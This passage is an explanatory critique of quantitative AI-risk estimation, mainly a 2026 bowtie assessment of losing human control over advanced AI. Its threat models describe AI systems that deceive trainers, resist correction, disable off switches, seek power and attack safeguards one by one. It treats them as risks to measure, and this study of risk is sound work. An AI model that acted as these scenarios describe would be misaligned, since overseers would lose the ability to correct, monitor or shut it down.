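Careful questioning can help even without weights. David Manheim, a researcher who interviewed specialists in infectious disease, found that many rejected the idea that a natural disease could kill a billion people. He asked them for a fundamental reason it could not happen, and then what properties such a disease would need. All but one then gave useful estimates. The last still thought it impossible but could now give a reason, that public health measures would always be sufficient. An assessor of AI risk could include a similar belief about AI in a diagram as a barrier and examine it separately.

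Beard and colleagues rated ten methods for estimating existential risk on four criteria. Rigor is how well a method uses the limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it handles what people don't know. Accessibility is how easily a small research group could use it, and utility is how much it helps with policy and communication.

| Method | Rigor | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
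| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted averages of experts | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
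| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple models and historical rates | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |

No method does well on everything. The top-rated method works for asteroids and climate change, for which scientists have detailed models, but there is no comparable model of AI and society. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of the events that influence it. It handles events that depend on each other better than a fault tree does, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

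For AI, Beard and colleagues recommended replacing loose surveys with structured questioning, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons, and answer again. The ratings are the three researchers' informal judgments of each procedure and do not measure how accurate its results have been. Participants in the tournament and the 2023 collaboration have since tried structured discussion of AI, and the collaboration's two sides finished with estimates that differed by a factor of more than 160. When experts disagree that much, an assessor should run the calculation separately with each group's figures and publish both results, because a single average would hide the disagreement.

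## A worked example: the 2026 bowtie assessment of losing control of AI

The June 2026 preprint *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* builds a bowtie diagram, assigns a probability to every threat and barrier, and estimates a 12.8% chance, or about 1 in 8, that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. An appendix lists the inputs, so readers can check the calculation with a pocket calculator.

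### The six threats

The top event is the loss of human control over advanced AI with "autonomous strategic agency". The assessment doesn't specify how complete the loss has to be. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, distinguishes three degrees: a "deviation" that does limited harm, a "bounded" loss that people could still contain, perhaps with great difficulty, and a "strict" loss. An expert could reasonably assign very different probabilities to the three.

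The diagram has six threats on the left, each with two or three preventive barriers. The barriers total 17, but only 11 are different because some appear under more than one threat. The assessment treats all 17 as independent.

Two of the threats are deceptive alignment and loss of corrigibility. The term "deceptive alignment" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) and describes an AI that behaves as its trainers want only because this helps it pursue a different goal. Corrigibility is an AI's openness to correction, and an AI that loses it keeps whatever values it has.

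The table shows the most likely value for each input. The last column is a recalculation that multiplies the values in each row.

| Threat | Likelihood by 2070 | Chance that each barrier fails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | Containment 60%, limits on computing power and model size 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.62% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | Safety tests and audits 50%, international governance 55%, limits on computing power and model size 40% | 1.98% |
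| Deceptive alignment | 20% | Corrigibility training 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.70% |
| Loss of corrigibility | 12% | Oversight protocols 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.49% |
| Subverted off switches | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, redundant kill switches 60%, limits on computing power and model size 40% | 2.18% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | Access control 45%, international governance 55% | 2.48% |

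For the first threat, the calculation is 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.0162. The bowtie assessment adds the six products, which gives 12.4% with these values.

The assessment's reported total of 12.8% is slightly higher because it comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. Each input has a low, a most likely and a high value, and the simulation draws random values from a triangular distribution, which makes values near the most likely one come up most often. Four of the six threats have ranges that extend further above the most likely value than below it. Deceptive alignment, for example, runs from 15% to 30% with a most likely value of 20%, so its average draw is 21.7%. Using the average of every range instead of the most likely value gives a total of 12.9%, almost the same as the simulation's. The simulation therefore mainly adds a range around the total, reported as 11.3% to 14.4%.

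Each of the model's 1,000 runs produces a probability that humans lose control, and those probabilities cluster around 12.8%. The assessment also misdescribes the model when it states that the barriers prevent loss of control in about 87% of simulations, because no run simulates a world in which humans keep or lose control.

Misuse has the lowest likelihood of the six threats but the second-highest product, because it has only two barriers. All 17 failure probabilities lie between 40% and 65% and average 51%, so each barrier roughly halves the probability along its line. Adding one more barrier with a 50% chance of failure to every line would halve the total to 6.2%. The total therefore depends heavily on the choice of how many barriers to include, much as the result of a chain of conditional steps can depend on the number of steps.

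The misuse line also lacks a step for misuse turning into loss of control. Someone who uses an obedient AI as a weapon still controls it, and the assessment's stated scope excludes such cases. If misuse led to loss of control in one case out of ten, the line would contribute 0.25% instead of 2.48%.

### Adding up the threats

Adding the products is correct only if no two of the pathways can happen together. The assessment assumes that the threats are "mutually exclusive with negligible overlap", but its own numbers conflict with this, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 100%. The most likely values for the six threats add up to 89%, which is possible, but the high values add up to 128%. In about 9% of random draws from the stated ranges, the six probabilities add up to more than 100%.

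The assumption is also implausible, because an AI that seeks power would have reasons to deceive its developers and disable its off switch. Such an AI would pose three of the six threats at once. The appendix even describes loss of corrigibility as a subset of alignment failures.

If the six pathways are independent instead, the OR rule gives 11.8%. If they overlap as much as possible, so that the less likely ones happen only when the most likely one does, the total is 2.7%. So the products in the table allow any total from 2.7% to 12.4%, depending on how much the pathways overlap, and the assessment's method always gives the highest.

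Other choices make the total too low. An AI that is already deceptive has kept the wrong goals through alignment training, yet the model multiplies the 20% chance of deceptive alignment by a 45% chance that alignment techniques fail. The loss-of-corrigibility line has the same problem. In the off-switch line, the threat is that the AI has subverted its off switches, but two of the barriers are also off switches. If the threat likelihoods already include these failures, the model counts the safeguards twice. Removing alignment techniques from the deceptive-alignment and loss-of-corrigibility lines, and both shutdown barriers from the off-switch line, raises the sum from 12.4% to 21.0%.

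### Where the inputs came from

The authors describe their inputs as coming from experts and published literature. They took figures from earlier publications rather than interviewing anyone for the study, and explained each choice in a column of notes. For 11 of the 17 preventive barriers, they noted that there is "no direct quote" for the value or its range and that they inferred it.

Some of the assessment's inferences are very loose. Its estimate that containment fails 50% to 70% of the time is based on games in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another, playing its guard, to let it out. The AI player won many of these games, but not all. The note on containment also quotes a warning about deceptive AI and attributes it to RAND. The quotation comes from Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*,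 which is not the RAND report in the preprint's reference list.

Several notes attribute percentages to *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan that the company Gladstone AI prepared for the US State Department. According to these notes, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) fails about 40% to 60% of the time against advanced deception, and access controls prevent about 45% of proliferation. The reference list links to the plan's executive summary, which contains no percentages. The figures may come from the full plan, but readers can't confirm them from the link.

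The bowtie assessment uses other numbers to estimate things their source did not. It cites Carlsmith for a 65% chance that power-seeking AI resists being shut down, but he gave 65% to steps 1 and 4 of his chain, and neither is about shutdown. It also cites his 40% for step 3, which is about how hard safe systems are to build, to support a 45% chance that alignment techniques fail and a 60% chance that corrigibility training fails.

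The note on deceptive alignment cites Hubinger and colleagues for a probability of about 20% to 40%, conditional on misalignment. In their paper, they mainly try to define the problem and work out when it might arise. Even if the figure is right, the model uses 20% as an unconditional probability. If the chance of misalignment were 50%, the unconditional probability would be 10% to 20%.

The authors also entered some success rates as failure rates. If access controls prevent 45% of proliferation, they fail 55% of the time, but the model uses 45% as their failure rate. Four of the barriers on the right-hand side have the same mistake. For example, according to the notes, human override of AI decisions mitigates about 55% of the harm, but the model gives it a 55% chance of failure. Correcting the access-control figure raises the sum only from 12.4% to 13.0%. The mistake has little effect because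 most of the inputs are close to 50%, so the success and failure rates are about the same.

### Agreement with the experts

The authors say their results align with expert estimates, and they compare the 12.8% with five such estimates. Four of the five sources also supplied inputs to the assessment, and the fifth is an earlier edition of one of those four, the AI Impacts survey.

In their notes, the authors base one threat on the survey's median estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment, writing that a "median 5% extinction risk implies ~18% for power-seeking". They don't explain how they got from 5% to 18%. For alignment techniques, they cite the survey's 10% figure and Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI. They then use the same estimates to check the result. A model built partly from published estimates will tend to produce a similar estimate,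 so the agreement adds little support.

Using these estimates as inputs also risks counting safeguards twice, because the researchers who gave the estimates presumably already allowed for some effort to prevent a catastrophe.

The assessment compares its 12.8% probability of losing control with Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates for existential catastrophe, which is a different event. Humans might lose control and later recover it, so loss of control should be the more likely of the two. The assessment also compares its result with a range of 10% to 80% for loss of control of superintelligent AI, credited to Gladstone. Doubling every threat likelihood would have raised the result to about 26%, which is still within that range.

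### After control is lost

The right-hand side of the bowtie has six consequences, each with a severity score and two or three mitigating barriers. The authors assume that a consequence follows loss of control unless one of its barriers works. Multiplying its barriers' failure probabilities therefore gives the chance of that consequence after loss of control. Multiplying the result by 12.8% gives the consequence's overall probability by 2070. Both percentage columns are recalculated from the printed inputs.

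| Consequence | Severity (1–10) | Chance if control is lost | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapse | 8 | 22.5% | 2.9% |
| Social and economic breakdown | 7 | 27.5% | 3.5% |
| Resource shortages | 8 | 22.5% | 2.9% |
| Permanent lock-in of non-human values | 9 | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Human marginalization, disempowerment or extinction | 10 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| Cascading global failures | 10 | 27.5% | 3.5% |

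The assessment summarizes this side with an "expected severity" of 1.85 out of 10, which it describes as conditional on loss of control. It concludes that mitigation is effective in most scenarios and that, even if control is lost, the barriers catch about 75% of the potential harm.

That conclusion mistakenly treats the score as a description of what happens if control is lost. The stated formula multiplies each consequence's severity by its overall probability, which already includes the 12.8% chance of losing control. The score is low mainly because control is probably never lost.

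Without the 12.8%, as the description requires, the sum is 14.1, which is impossible for an average on a scale that ends at 10. The sum is too large because the consequences can happen together (their chances after loss of control add up to 162%), so the formula can count the same disaster several times. If infrastructure collapses and resources run short, for example, it adds two scores of 8.

One way to repair the score is to count only the worst consequence that occurs, and to score zero if none does. If the consequences are independent once control is lost, there is an 85% chance that at least one of the six occurs, and a 44% chance that at least one with the maximum severity of 10 occurs. The expected severity is then 7.9. Loss of control now looks disastrous in most cases, although the barriers and failure probabilities have not changed.

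The published range for the score, 1.75 to 1.96, also looks too narrow. The probability of losing control varies by about 12% either side of its median, so a score that has this probability as a factor should vary by at least as much, but it varies by only about 6%. The simulation of severity may have used a fixed probability, which would contradict the paper's description of the method.

The assessment does not give a probability of extinction. The closest branch, at 2.9%, combines extinction with marginalization and disempowerment, in which people survive. To separate them, an assessor would need to estimate the probability that everyone dies, given that this branch occurs. If that probability were 10%, the chance of extinction through this branch would be about 0.3%, and if it were 50%, the chance would be about 1.5%.

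The total could also be higher than 2.9%. The notes describe the cascading failures in the last row as "compounding to extinction", so some of that row's 3.5% may belong in the total. How much it would add depends on how often the two consequences happen together, and the model has no input for this.

### Which inputs matter most

The assessment tested how much the probability of losing control changes when one group of inputs at a time is set to its low values and then to its high ones. The likelihoods of the six threats had by far the largest effect. Setting all six to their low values reduced the probability to 8.2%, and setting them to their high values raised it to 17.9%. Recalculating from the appendix gives 8.2% and 18.0%.

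Alignment techniques had the second-largest effect, moving the total between about 11.5% and 14.1%. The assessment tested only four groups of barriers and left out two that appear on more than one line: limits on computing power and model size, and monitoring. The table adds them, using the same method.

| Inputs changed | Number of threat lines | Change in the total, either way | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
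| Likelihoods of the threats | 6 | 36–40% | Reported |
| Limits on computing power and model size | 3 | 11.5% | Recalculated |
| Alignment techniques | 3 | 10.5% | Reported |
| Monitoring | 2 | 7% | Recalculated |
| International governance | 2 | 5–6% | Reported |
| Off switches | 1 | 5–6% | Reported |
| Access control | 1 | 4% | Reported |

These are percentages of the total, not percentage points. A policymaker who saw only the published chart would not know that limits on computing power and model size have a larger effect than any group of barriers the authors tested.

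The ranking mostly reflects where the assessment placed each measure on the diagram. Access control comes last because it appears on only one line, and even perfect access control could remove only that line's 2.5 percentage points. Perfect alignment techniques would remove three lines and 5.8 points, as would perfect limits on computing power and model size. If the assessment had also placed access control on the self-improvement line, on the grounds that vetting could keep reckless developers away from powerful models, it would have ranked higher without any new evidence about how well vetting works.

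The test does show that better evidence would help most with the threat likelihoods, which matter more than any group of barriers and are among the least well supported inputs. For example, the assessment bases its 15% likelihood for runaway self-improvement partly on a survey forecast, which it reports as a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. The 2023 survey it cites put that date at 2047, and neither date indicates how likely such an AI would be to improve itself out of control.

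Readers can find all these problems because the bowtie assessment gives a low, a most likely and a high value for every threat and barrier, with a reason for each. Jackson and colleagues observe that most work on catastrophic AI risk handles uncertainty through narrative discussion or a range of scenarios, without an explicit probability model. A critic of such work can object to its conclusions but can't recalculate them. With the bowtie, someone who thinks deceptive alignment has a 60% chance instead of 20% can triple that line to 8.1%, which raises the sum from 12.4% to 17.8%.

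## Safeguards that fail together and ranges that are too narrow

The 2026 bowtie assessment's total of 12.8% depends on its explicit assumption that each barrier works or fails independently of the others. Its narrow range of 11.3% to 14.4% depends on a similar assumption that errors in the inputs are independent. Changing either assumption can move the result well outside that range, even if every published input stays the same.

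### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail for the same reason. Two pumps of the same design can have the same defect. A crew that installs both can make the same mistake twice, and one flood can stop both if they are in the same basement. Risk studies of nuclear plants have repeatedly found that common-cause failures are the main reason systems with backups fail.

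Analysts at the NRC treat a fault in one component as evidence about the others. If an inspector finds that a company has maintained one pump badly, the analysts raise both the probability that this pump fails and the probability that all the similar pumps fail together. In their experience, the second adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the added risk.

The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. The analyst divides each component's failure probability, Q, into a part from shared causes, βQ, and a part from the component's own problems, (1 − β)Q. For n identical components,

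P(all fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ.

The beta factor model assumes that when the shared cause occurs, every component in the group fails. *Beta Factor Model*, a manual page from the engineering software company PTC, keeps only the term for the shared cause, because several separate failures at once are usually very unlikely.

Suppose an AI system has two off switches, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both switches fail 1 time in 10,000. If 10% of each switch's failures come from a shared cause (a β of 10%), both fail about 1 time in 925. Adding a third switch reduces the chance that all of them fail to 1 in a million if the failures are independent, but only to 1 in 999 with the shared cause. Halving β to 5% helps more, because two switches then fail together about 1 time in 1,700, which is better than any number of switches with a β of 10%.

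The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, also covers the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models. These allow for a shared cause that disables only some of the components, but they need more inputs.

### What AI safeguards have in common

Several barriers in the bowtie could fail because of one flawed training method. The line for deceptive alignment includes corrigibility training, alignment techniques and monitoring. The first two would probably both reward a system for behavior its trainers approve of. If this teaches the system to look obedient only when someone is watching, both fail for the same reason, and monitoring becomes harder. If the developer also uses a copy of the system as the monitor, the copy may have the same blind spots or even the same goals.

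The AI itself can also be a common cause of safeguard failures. Unlike a flood that disables several pumps, an AI trying to escape might deliberately attack each safeguard in turn, or wait until several are weak. Even without such a plan, an AI capable enough to get past one barrier is more likely to get past the next. Jackson and colleagues give the example of hacking, where a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. They report that most current risk models nevertheless treat their parameters as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified".

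Other barriers depend on politics. Safety audits, international governance, and limits on computing power and model size, all on the bowtie's power-seeking line, work only if governments and companies are willing to slow down. An arms race between two countries could remove that willingness, and developers would then skip the audits, ignore the agreements and buy all the computing power they could get.

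### The bowtie with dependent barriers

The bowtie's total depends on how often the barriers on a line fail together. On the deceptive-alignment line, the three barriers fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail together 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 13.5% of the time. They cannot all fail more often than the most reliable one does, so the maximum is 45%. With a 20% likelihood for the threat, the line contributes 2.7% if the barriers are independent and 9% at the maximum.

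The table repeats this for all six lines. The last column assumes a 10% chance that the barriers on a line fail together as much as possible and a 90% chance that they are independent.

| Threat | Independent barriers | Barriers fail together | 10% weight on failing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 1.6% | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| Power-seeking | 2.0% | 7.2% | 2.5% |
| Deceptive alignment | 2.7% | 9.0% | 3.3% |
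| Loss of corrigibility | 1.5% | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Subverted off switches | 2.2% | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| Malicious misuse | 2.5% | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Sum | 12.4% | 37.7% | 15.0% |

If the barriers fail together, each line is only as safe as its best barrier. The sum then triples to 37.7%, or 32% if the probabilities are combined with the OR rule instead of added.

Complete dependence is unrealistic, but even a little dependence can move the sum outside the published range. The 15.0% in the last column is outside it, and a weight of 8% would also have been enough. Nobody has measured the right weight. A weight of 50% would give a sum of 25.1%.

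Dependence can also lower the total. If a developer designed its monitoring to catch the cases that training misses, the two barriers would fail together less often than if they were independent. Overlap between the lines lowers the total too. If the barriers on each line failed together and the six lines overlapped completely, the total would be 9%, the size of the largest line.

The bowtie paper acknowledges that correlated failures could make its estimate too low. It also interprets the slightly longer upper tail of its simulated results as a sign of such failures, but they can't have produced the tail because the simulation draws every barrier independently. The tail comes from multiplying uncertain numbers and from input ranges that extend further up than down.

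### Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian network, an analyst can draw a shared cause as a separate event, with arrows to the barriers it affects. Each barrier has a table of its chances of failing in each state of the cause.

In an invented example, an AI has a 50% chance of being skilled at deception. Each of three barriers fails 80% of the time if the AI is skilled and 20% of the time if it isn't. Given the AI's skill, one barrier's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails.

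| | AI skilled at deception | AI not skilled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given barrier fails | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| All three fail | 51.2% | 0.8% | 26% |

Each barrier fails half the time overall, much like those in the bowtie. Three independent barriers with that failure rate would all fail 12.5% of the time, but these three fail together 26% of the time.

The network can also be used to update probabilities after a failure. If the first barrier fails, the probability that the AI is skilled at deception rises from 50% to 80% by Bayes' theorem, and the probability that the second barrier fails rises from 50% to 68%. The NRC's analysts make the same kind of inference from a badly maintained pump.

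The drawback is that the network requires more estimates. Three independent barriers require three probabilities, while even this small network requires seven, one for the AI's skill and two for each barrier. Each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the number of probabilities required for a barrier, so a barrier with five causes requires 32 and one with ten requires 1,024.

Specifying a correlation for every pair of inputs also takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with 5 parameters has 10 pairs and a model with 10 has 45. The 23 inputs on the bowtie's left side make 253 pairs. There is little evidence for any of these correlations, and Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty about them can defeat the purpose of adding them. An assessor could compromise by including only the strongest shared cause. For the bowtie's 11 different preventive barriers, that would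 take 23 probabilities instead of 11.

A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops. An AI might weaken human oversight, gain power as a result, and use that power to weaken oversight further. To represent this loop, an analyst has to extend the network, for example by drawing a separate copy of each event for every year.

### Why the published range is so narrow

The published range is meant to express epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than chance variation. Its width depends on how the Monte Carlo simulation draws the inputs.

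The graph of a triangular distribution rises in a straight line from the low value to the most likely value, then falls in a straight line to the high value. For the likelihood of deceptive alignment, these values are 15%, 20% and 30%. To draw a likelihood from this distribution, a computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 and finds the point with that share of the triangle's area to its left. A random number of 0.12 gives a likelihood of 18%, and 0.76 gives 24%.

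In one run, the computer might draw 18% for this threat and 63%, 47% and 44% for its barriers. Multiplying them gives 2.3% for the line. The computer does the same for the other five lines and adds the six results. After 1,000 runs, the analyst removes the 50 lowest and 50 highest totals and reports the range of the rest as a 90% interval.

The deceptive-alignment line can range from 1.1% to 6.9%. The total varies much less in proportion, because low draws for some inputs usually offset high draws for others. Similarly, one die can land on anything from 1 to 6, but the average of 23 dice falls between about 2.9 and 4.1 nine times out of ten.

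Setting all 23 inputs to their low values gives a total of 4.3%, and setting them all to their high values gives 30.1%. The simulation almost never produces a total near either figure, because it draws each input independently, and the chance that all 23 fall below their medians in the same run is about 1 in 8 million.

Real errors are unlikely to cancel so neatly. An assessor who underestimates how capable AI will become will probably set the probabilities of most threats and barrier failures too low. The inputs also share sources. For example, the figures for alignment techniques and corrigibility training both draw on the same 40% from Carlsmith. If that number is misleading, both inputs are probably wrong in the same direction.

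The next table shows how the range changes under different assumptions about errors. All rows except the first are recalculated from the bowtie's printed ranges.

| Assumption | Range for the total |
|---|---|
| Published 90% interval | 11.3–14.4% |
| All 23 inputs drawn independently, 90% interval | About 11.1–14.8% |
| A barrier on several lines drawn once per run, 90% interval | About 10.7–15.2% |
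| All inputs high or low together, 90% interval | 6.4–23.5% |
| Every input at its lowest or highest value | 4.3–30.1% |

The recalculated interval for independent draws is slightly wider than the published one, and the published description of the method does not explain the difference. Correlating the errors makes the interval about five times as wide as either of these, even though the range of each input stays the same.

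The interval is narrow mainly because the authors assumed, rather than found, that errors in the inputs are unrelated. More runs would only locate the same interval more precisely. The authors nonetheless regard its narrowness as a sign that their results are robust, and contrast it with a range of 10% to 80% from an expert survey.

The input ranges may also be too narrow. The range for every preventive barrier extends ten percentage points on either side of its most likely value, whether the barrier is vetting customers, which companies already do, or containing a runaway superintelligence, which nobody has tried. By comparison, Carlsmith's reviewers gave estimates from 0.5% to 95% for the step in which humanity loses power.

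### Does uncertainty make the risk smaller?

Two analyses of Carlsmith's six-step chain treated uncertainty in nearly the same way but disagreed about its implications. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) concluded that most experts overestimate the risk by almost a factor of ten. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) concluded that the resulting reduction in the risk estimate is an illusion.

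Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They answered questions about a version of the chain that assumed artificial general intelligence would be invented and excluded catastrophes that people cause deliberately. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%.

Bates then generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts. Each one combined a random person's answer to the first question, a random person's answer to the second, and so on, multiplying the six answers together. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, which Bates presented as the best estimate. Slightly more than half the forecasts were below 3%, so Bates also concluded that the risk is probably below 3%. About 5% of the forecasts were 50% or higher.

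One low answer is enough to produce a low forecast, and no later answer can make up for it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged. Bates checked that the method does not lower every estimate: when the answers varied by no more than 1% around Carlsmith's figures, the result was almost the same as Carlsmith's.

A smaller chain shows why the low figure is misleading. An assessor thinks a catastrophe requires two steps, and that each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with no idea which. There are four equally likely combinations:

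| First step | Second step | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |

The median and geometric mean of the risk are both 9%. The ordinary mean is 25%, which is what the assessor would get by using 50% for both steps.

A simple example shows which figure is the chance of catastrophe. Four urns hold 100 balls each, of which 81, 9, 9 and 1 are black, and someone draws a ball from an urn picked at random. Each of the 400 balls is equally likely to be drawn and 100 are black, so the chance of a black ball is 25%. Three of the four urns hold fewer than 10 black balls, but that does not make the chance of drawing one less than 10%. An insurer that charged $9 a draw and paid $100 for each black ball would lose $16 a draw on average.

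Someone can believe both that the risk is probably below 10% and that the chance of catastrophe is 25%, because the 25% is a mean that includes the possibility of a much higher risk. A decision about whether to accept the risk should therefore be based on the mean.

Martin and colleagues built an interactive model in which users set the six probabilities with sliders and choose how uncertain to be about them. To represent uncertainty, they fitted curves to the spread of answers from Carlsmith's reviewers. Starting from Carlsmith's own figures, they then increased the uncertainty. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean barely moved. They explained this with a formula for the mean, E, of a product:

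E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if x and y tend to be high together. If they are independent, it is zero and the mean of the product equals the product of the means, however uncertain x and y are. The mean in their model still fell very slightly because they held each step's median constant instead of its mean.

They also pointed out that the effect reverses if the chain describes survival. Suppose the two steps in the small example are requirements for avoiding catastrophe. The mean chance of survival is then 25% and the median is 9%, so the mean risk is 75% and the median risk is 91%. Anyone who relied on the median would now conclude that uncertainty increases the risk.

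Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy that seems to have room for many. The method works there because, as Martin and colleagues explain, the Fermi paradox is about the chance that the number of civilizations is below one, which can't be worked out from the average number. Bates quotes an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates either 10 billion alien civilizations or none. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that humans are alone. In Carlsmith's chain, however, each result is already a probability of catastrophe, so the results have to be averaged.

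The mean depends on the assumed covariance between steps. If one expert gives both steps in the small example 90% and another gives both 10%, their totals are 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers at random, as in the synthetic forecasts, lowers the mean to 25% because it removes the covariance, which is 16 percentage points. Likewise, the survey's synthetic forecasts had a mean of about 9.6%, but multiplying each person's own six answers and then averaging gives about 17.3%. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Martin and colleagues also treated the steps as independent, although they thought the true covariances were probably not zero.

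The spread of estimates is still useful to someone who can investigate before deciding. If a study could reveal which urn a person had been given, they could refuse the one with 81 black balls, and the average risk of the other three would be 6.3%. Bates recommended spending much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and thought the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

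### When the model itself is wrong

Better treatment of dependence and uncertainty cannot repair a diagram that leaves out an important pathway or rests on a mistaken theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a risk report gives only the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

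P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

In their main example, a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument alone then adds a risk of 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far better explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

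In many fields, serious mistakes are more common than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Another study found errors, mostly from rounding and copying, in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

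An estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics, but their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

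An argument with many steps has many places for such errors. One safety analysis of an American particle accelerator concluded that the chance of it destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than 2 in a billion. Two researchers found a flaw after the accelerator had been running for five years. The corrected estimate was even lower than the original, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

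Allowing for the chance that an estimate's reasoning is wrong matters most when the estimate is extreme. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, David Thorstad gave the lowest total, 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. A reader who thinks there is a 1% chance that Thorstad's reasoning is wrong, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is, should put the risk at about 0.05%, which is 2,500 times Thorstad's estimate. The same correction lowers estimates close to 100%.

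Ord and colleagues expect the correction to be negligible for moderate estimates, perhaps the difference between 10% and 10.001%. That is true when a serious flaw is very unlikely, but models of AI catastrophe are too new and too hard to test for anyone to assume this. A reader who thinks there is only a 50% chance that the bowtie's argument is sound would give its estimate no more weight than their own. If they would otherwise put the risk of losing control at 5%, the combined figure is 8.9%, and if they would otherwise put it at 30%, the combined figure is 21.4%.

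Even 50% is too high for the bowtie, given the known errors in its logic. Ord and colleagues require a model only to be adequate for its purpose, not exactly right. The bowtie may be adequate for showing how several moderately likely threats can add up to a substantial risk, but not for distinguishing a risk of 12.8% from one of 5% or 30%.

Martin and colleagues allow for this kind of error in their interactive model. Users can weigh Carlsmith's chain against broader considerations, such as the accuracy of past predictions of catastrophe and of revolutionary technology. Participants in a workshop on the model suggested weighting the two equally, which would give the broader considerations more weight than they have by default.

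Another remedy is to add independent arguments. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for taking this approach to the danger of black holes. The study gave three arguments, and the collider would be dangerous only if all three failed. The first was that any black hole the collider made would evaporate almost at once. The second was that, if the first was wrong, the black hole would probably be unable to lose its electric charge, and similar ones created by cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. The third was that, if the second was wrong too, the black hole would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or be of a kind that would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

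Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend building several AI risk models with different structures, as weather forecasters combine the results of several models. Even if two models give different estimates of a risk, the same safeguard might reduce it most in both, which could be enough to make a funding decision.

But models can have common-cause failures too. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1% if they are independent. With a beta factor of 50%, meaning that half of each argument's 10% comes from a shared source, it is about 5%. Published estimates of AI risk have many sources in common. Bates, Martin and colleagues, and Good Judgment's superforecasters all worked with versions of Carlsmith's six steps, and the bowtie analysis used inputs from both Carlsmith and the AI Impacts survey. A mistake in Carlsmith's steps could therefore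 affect all of these estimates.

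## How nuclear engineers build and check their estimates

The first large nuclear assessment also gave uncertainty ranges that were too narrow and handled common-cause failures poorly. Nuclear engineers have since been able to check their estimates against fifty years of operating records and several accidents.

### One accident sequence

A full assessment of a power plant has three levels. At Level 1, analysts estimate how often an accident would damage the reactor core. At Level 2, they estimate how often radioactive material would then escape from the plant, and how much. At Level 3, they estimate the deaths, illness and other harm outside the plant.

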